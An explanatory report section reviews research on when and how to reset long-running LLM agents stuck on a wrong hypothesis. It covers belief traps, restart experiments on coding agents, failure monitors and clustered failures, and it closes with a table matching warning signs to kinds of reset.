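Long-running agents often clear their context and keep only notes, such as the summary of past actions in *KISS Sorcar* (2026). *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes coding agents that ran for tens of hours. After a few hours they became less active and fell into idle loops, even though the software summarised long conversations. It helped to restart the session every hour, with a warning five minutes beforehand to update the memory files. This kind of reset can get an idle agent working again, but it preserves the notes, so the shop's agent would reread "the cache is stale" and carry on as before. Resetting can also lower performance, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, which scored much lower with notes alone.

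To drop only the hypotheses, someone has to separate them from the observations. The note "Stale again" mixes the two, so the engineer would have to return to the log and record that the old price appeared. If the engineer rolls the agent back instead, they would have to go back to before step 5, when it noted that the cache was probably stale. Even after a full restart, the agent may suspect the cache first, because the model's training is unchanged.

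### When more evidence stops helping

If an agent updates well enough, more tests will eventually correct it, and a reset only wastes work. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, analyse when this stops being true. They measure an agent's distance from the truth as

Ψ = −ln b

where b is the probability the agent gives to the true explanation. The distance is zero when the agent is certain of the truth, 0.92 when b is 0.4, and 2.30 when b is 0.1. A useful test reduces this distance on average for a perfect Bayesian. An agent that updates imperfectly makes less progress, and Zou and colleagues assume that the shortfall grows with the distance.

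For example, suppose a perfect update would reduce the distance by 0.5 on average, and the agent's shortfall is 0.4Ψ − 0.2. Its expected progress is then

0.5 − (0.4Ψ − 0.2) = 0.7 − 0.4Ψ

This is positive only when Ψ is below 1.75, that is, when b is above 0.17. An agent that gives the faulty server a probability of 0.4 will tend to find it, while one that gives it 0.1 will tend to move further away with each test. Zou and colleagues call the region where b is below 0.17 a belief trap. The analysis concerns averages, so a lucky result can still help a trapped agent.

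The assumption is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Zou and colleagues tested it on one task, in which an agent works out a user's taste in films. The errors of two Qwen models grew with distance, but the researchers started their fitted line at a point where large errors appeared, which made a rising line more likely.

Zou and colleagues used the idea to improve training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. If the model begins an attempt with good questions but then wanders until it fails, training penalizes the good questions too. Their method, T³, ends an attempt when progress seems to have stopped. The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-7B with and without T³ under three training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and GSPO).

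| Task | When T³ ended a run | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a number | A guess contradicted earlier answers | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Identify hidden circuits | Three turns ruled out no candidates | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| Estimate film preferences | The estimate got worse twice in a row | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
| Recommend a film | The estimate got worse twice in a row | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

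Part of the gain from T³ may come from shorter runs alone. On the circuit task with PPO, ending runs at random with a 10% chance at each step raised the score from 61.7 to 69.0, almost half of T³'s gain. With a 50% chance, the score fell to 13.2, so stopping too early can be far worse than not stopping early at all.

T³ changes how a model learns and does not restart an agent that is already running. A scaffold could still check a running agent for some of the same signs, such as a guess that contradicts an earlier result or several tests in a row that rule nothing out.

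### Repairing an attempt or starting afresh

Programming gives more direct evidence about restarts, because tests show whether each attempt worked. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, had 18 models write short programs and repair the ones that failed. They describe the value of each further attempt with a curve:

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

E₀ is the share of problems solved at the first try, t is the number of repair attempts, and λ is the rate of decay. The value halves every ln 2 / λ attempts, which is about two attempts for Codestral 22B (λ = 0.34) and about half an attempt for GPT-3.5 Turbo (λ = 1.33). Models solve the easy problems first, so later attempts face harder ones, and the curve could fall even if models didn't get stuck on their first idea.

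The better evidence comes from fresh starts. Adnan and Kuhn gave nine models the same total of six attempts, but cleared the conversation once the curve predicted a 50% or 80% loss of value. Average accuracy across the models rose from 81.2% to 85.2% with the earlier restart and 84.7% with the later one. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, from 72.6% to 82.3%, while two models each solved one fewer problem with the earlier restart. Adnan and Kuhn didn't try restarts at other times, so we don't know whether the curve is a good guide to when to restart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, didn't need a restart because it solved every problem within about two attempts.

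*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) suggests that fresh starts help because models tend to repeat a failed attempt when they are shown it. When small models were shown their own failed program, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when they were shown only the original task. After eight retries, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had solved 74.9% of the tasks by starting afresh each time and 68.8% when shown its failed program. Also showing the test results made no difference. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Showing the failed program did the least harm to the models with the best first attempts, so today's much stronger models may gain less from starting afresh.

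More capable models can even benefit from remembering their failures. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to fix real bugs in Python programs. They restored the original code and had the model retry each fix with different information about the failure.

| What the new attempt received | Failures fixed (of 181) |
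|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 |
| A transcript of the failed attempt | 71 |
| The model's own lesson from the failure | 67 |
| Extracted test results and a list of changed files | 64 |
| The lesson and the extracted results | 72 |

None of the gains over a plain retry was statistically significant. The lesson contains the model's hypothesis about the cause, while the extracted results are mostly observations. Comparing the two is therefore close to a test of dropping the hypotheses, and it showed no clear difference. Some of the apparent gains were also less useful because models that had seen the earlier test results broke something else more often while fixing the bug.

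### What a false alarm costs

A reset can interrupt a run that was about to succeed. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to monitor coding agents and stop runs that seemed likely to fail. The agent then restarted without its earlier reasoning, either from scratch or with the option to inspect and reuse the old code changes.

At the most aggressive setting, the monitor stopped about 39 of every 100 runs by an agent on Qwen3.6-27B. About 23 of these would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. The published rates imply the following results per 100 runs:

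| Restart | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From nothing | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| With the old code changes available | 6.6 | 1.4 | 5.2 |

We can work out how accurate a monitor has to be. Let f be the share of stopped runs that would have failed, r the share of those that the restart rescues, and l the share of would-be successes that it loses. Restarting raises the success rate when f × r is greater than (1 − f) × l, that is, when

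f > l / (r + l)

For restarts from nothing, r was 0.202 and l was 0.275, so at least 58% of the stopped runs had to be real failures for restarting to help. Of the runs the monitor stopped, 59% were real failures, which explains why the gain was so small. When the code changes were available, r was 0.289 and l was 0.088, so 23% would have been enough.

This is the best evidence for keeping an agent's work while discarding its reasoning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of discarding the reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that written summaries kept new runs on the old approach, but they give no success rate for restarts with summaries. Code changes also express a hypothesis about the fault. The agent may have used them well because the prompt called them unverified and none were applied unless the agent chose to apply them.

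### The history may be clean while the system isn't

Deleting an agent's history doesn't undo what the agent did. The agent made the shop's cached pages expire sooner, and that change remains after a full restart. An agent that doesn't know about the change could mistake the unusual setting for the cause of the fault.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when an agent's history and its surroundings disagree. In their planning-grid experiment, a history that falsely showed a correct entry did harm. They also used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They stopped agents just after a change to a database, then either kept the change or undid it. Separately, they made the history show that the change had succeeded or failed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, and the table gives the percentage of tasks they completed.

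| | Change undone | Change kept |
|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 28 | 49 |
| History reports failure | 45 | 38 |

The models did better when the history was accurate, whether it reported success or failure. A false report of failure also led to duplicates. When the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the history was correct. The wording may explain part of the effect, since the failure message explicitly stated that no data had changed.

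These experiments altered histories but didn't delete them. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a study by Gumaan that tested deletion in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The models repeated a failed action most often when the failed step was removed and they retried from a clean context, since they then had no record of the mistake.

An engineer who rolls back an agent should therefore restore the system to the same point. If that is impossible, for instance because the agent has already emailed customers, the new run needs a list of the changes that remain.

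### Do restarts fail independently?

If three independent runs each fail with probability 0.4, all three fail with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. But some problems may cause every run to fail. Suppose 30% do, and runs on the others fail one time in seven. The average failure rate is still 40%, but now all three runs fail on about 30% of problems.

Real agents are closer to the second case. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compares published results for two coding agents that started each attempt afresh. One solved 33.2% of its tasks in a single attempt and 49.5% within five, but would have solved 86.7% within five if the attempts had been independent. The other agent's success rate rose from 26.8% to 44.1%, compared with the 79.0% expected from independent attempts.

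Yang blames a similar shortfall in a third system on failed attempts that stayed in the context. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and later ones with a lower probability p₁:

P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)^(K−1)

The system solved 76.1% of tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Yang calculated p₁ as 0.113 from these figures, so the model fits them perfectly, as it would almost any such pair. Fresh attempts were also far from independent, so hard tasks could explain the third system's results even if its context did no harm.

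Ye and colleagues' retries show the same clustering. Of the 181 failures, 63 were still failures after all five kinds of retry. If the retries had succeeded independently of one another at the same rates, only about 19 would have remained.

In a more extreme example, Mehta and Datta (*When Agents Commit Too Soon*, 2026) ran a Llama 3.1 70B agent ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for facts. The agent got 64 questions right every time and 23 wrong every time. If each run had an independent 30% chance of failing, which was the agent's average failure rate, the chance of ten wrong answers to a given question would be about six in a million.

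The 23 is probably too high, however, because the scoring behind the 30% failure rate counted an answer as correct only if it contained the expected text. In a later experiment with 100 questions, the same model got 92.3% right under a corrected method that also accepted similar wording. At that rate, at most seven questions could have been wrong every time. Many of the 23 may have been answered correctly in different words, although even seven would be far more than independence predicts.

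When repeated restarts all fail, new information may help more than another attempt. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) reports that up to five plain retries rescued 66.7% of failures on robot-programming tasks, while retries with fixed written guidance rescued 87.8%. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), a fresh agent solved 31.6% of scientific coding tasks without any memory, 36.8% with a structured record of one failed attempt, and 47.4% with a record drawn from three. Those percentages match 6, 7 and 9 successes out of 19, so the gains may come from very few tasks.

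### Can an engineer detect lock-in early?

Mehta and Datta looked for early signs inside the model. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers it uses to represent text. They measured how similar these states were across the ten runs on the same question, then compared that similarity with how much the runs varied in length.

Runs of the same question varied less when their hidden states were more similar, with a correlation of −0.35. The correlation was −0.65 in Qwen2.5 72B and −0.83 on a second set of questions. But much of this relationship came from evidence the runs shared. The similarity of the text the agents had found predicted their later behaviour better than the hidden states did (−0.63), and the hidden states predicted almost nothing once that similarity was controlled for. The correlation was also close to zero on the hard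 questions, where an early warning would be most useful.

Stable behaviour isn't a sign of correctness either. The agent's hidden states were about as similar across runs on questions it consistently got wrong as on those it got right, although the scoring problem makes this comparison unreliable. A second experiment gives better evidence. After the third step, Mehta and Datta told the agent to commit to one strategy. Average similarity between runs rose from 0.92 to nearly 1, but accuracy, measured with the corrected scoring, was slightly lower with the instruction (90.8%) than without it (92.3%).

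With three partial runs, a monitor could rank a question with variable runs above one with stable runs 81% of the time. That figure seems to come from an easier version of the test that left out the middle 60% of questions. An engineer couldn't use even a perfect monitor of this kind to decide whether to reset the shop's agent, because three runs that all blame the cache would look equally stable whether or not the cache was at fault. The engineer can learn more by checking whether the agent's explanation still fits its results.

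One sign, suggested by *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), is that corrections no longer change what the agent does. Anyone can check this without access to hidden states. For example, an agent may acknowledge a corrected requirement but keep editing the files it chose under the old plan. In the shop, by the time the old price has returned twice, the agent has enough evidence to lower the probability of a stale cache from 0.6 to 0.27. If it writes "stale again" and plans another clearing, the evidence isn't changing its behaviour.

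### A rule for choosing a reset

The table matches each sign to the smallest reset likely to help. Before any reset, the engineer should save the raw log and list every change the agent has made to the system.

| What the engineer sees | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent idles or its context is nearly full, but its explanation still fits the results | Clear the context and keep the notes | Reports from long runs, without a controlled comparison |
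| Two or more clear contrary results haven't changed the explanation or the next test | Keep the observations and useful work, and drop the hypotheses | Gains when coding agents kept only their code changes, but no clear difference in Ye and colleagues' test |
| The agent has changed the system because of a hypothesis that now looks wrong | Roll back the agent and the system together | Harm when histories and systems disagree, but no test of rollback as a cure for lock-in |
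| The notes are unreliable throughout, and a new attempt is cheap and easy to check | Restart fully | Gains on short programs, mostly with small or older models |
| Several fresh runs fail in the same way | Stop restarting and supply new information, another tool or another model | Strong evidence that failures cluster, but less on which change helps most |

Much of this rule is untested. The number of contrary results it requires is a judgement based on the shop's invented probabilities, and it should be higher when each result is weak evidence. T³'s limits of three or five unproductive turns worked in training but may be wrong for an agent at work. Nearly all the restart experiments used programming tasks, where a test suite detects failure. The shop's agent has no such test, and the right price can appear for a while even if the agent has fixed nothing.

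The biggest gap concerns the second row. None of these experiments compared all four resets from the same point in agents with long notes and a wrong hypothesis. Until one does, an engineer can limit the damage from a bad reset by running the new attempt beside the old one and keeping both sets of notes. If the new agent, given only the log, also identifies the cache as the cause, the engineer should check the ten servers directly instead of resetting the agent again.
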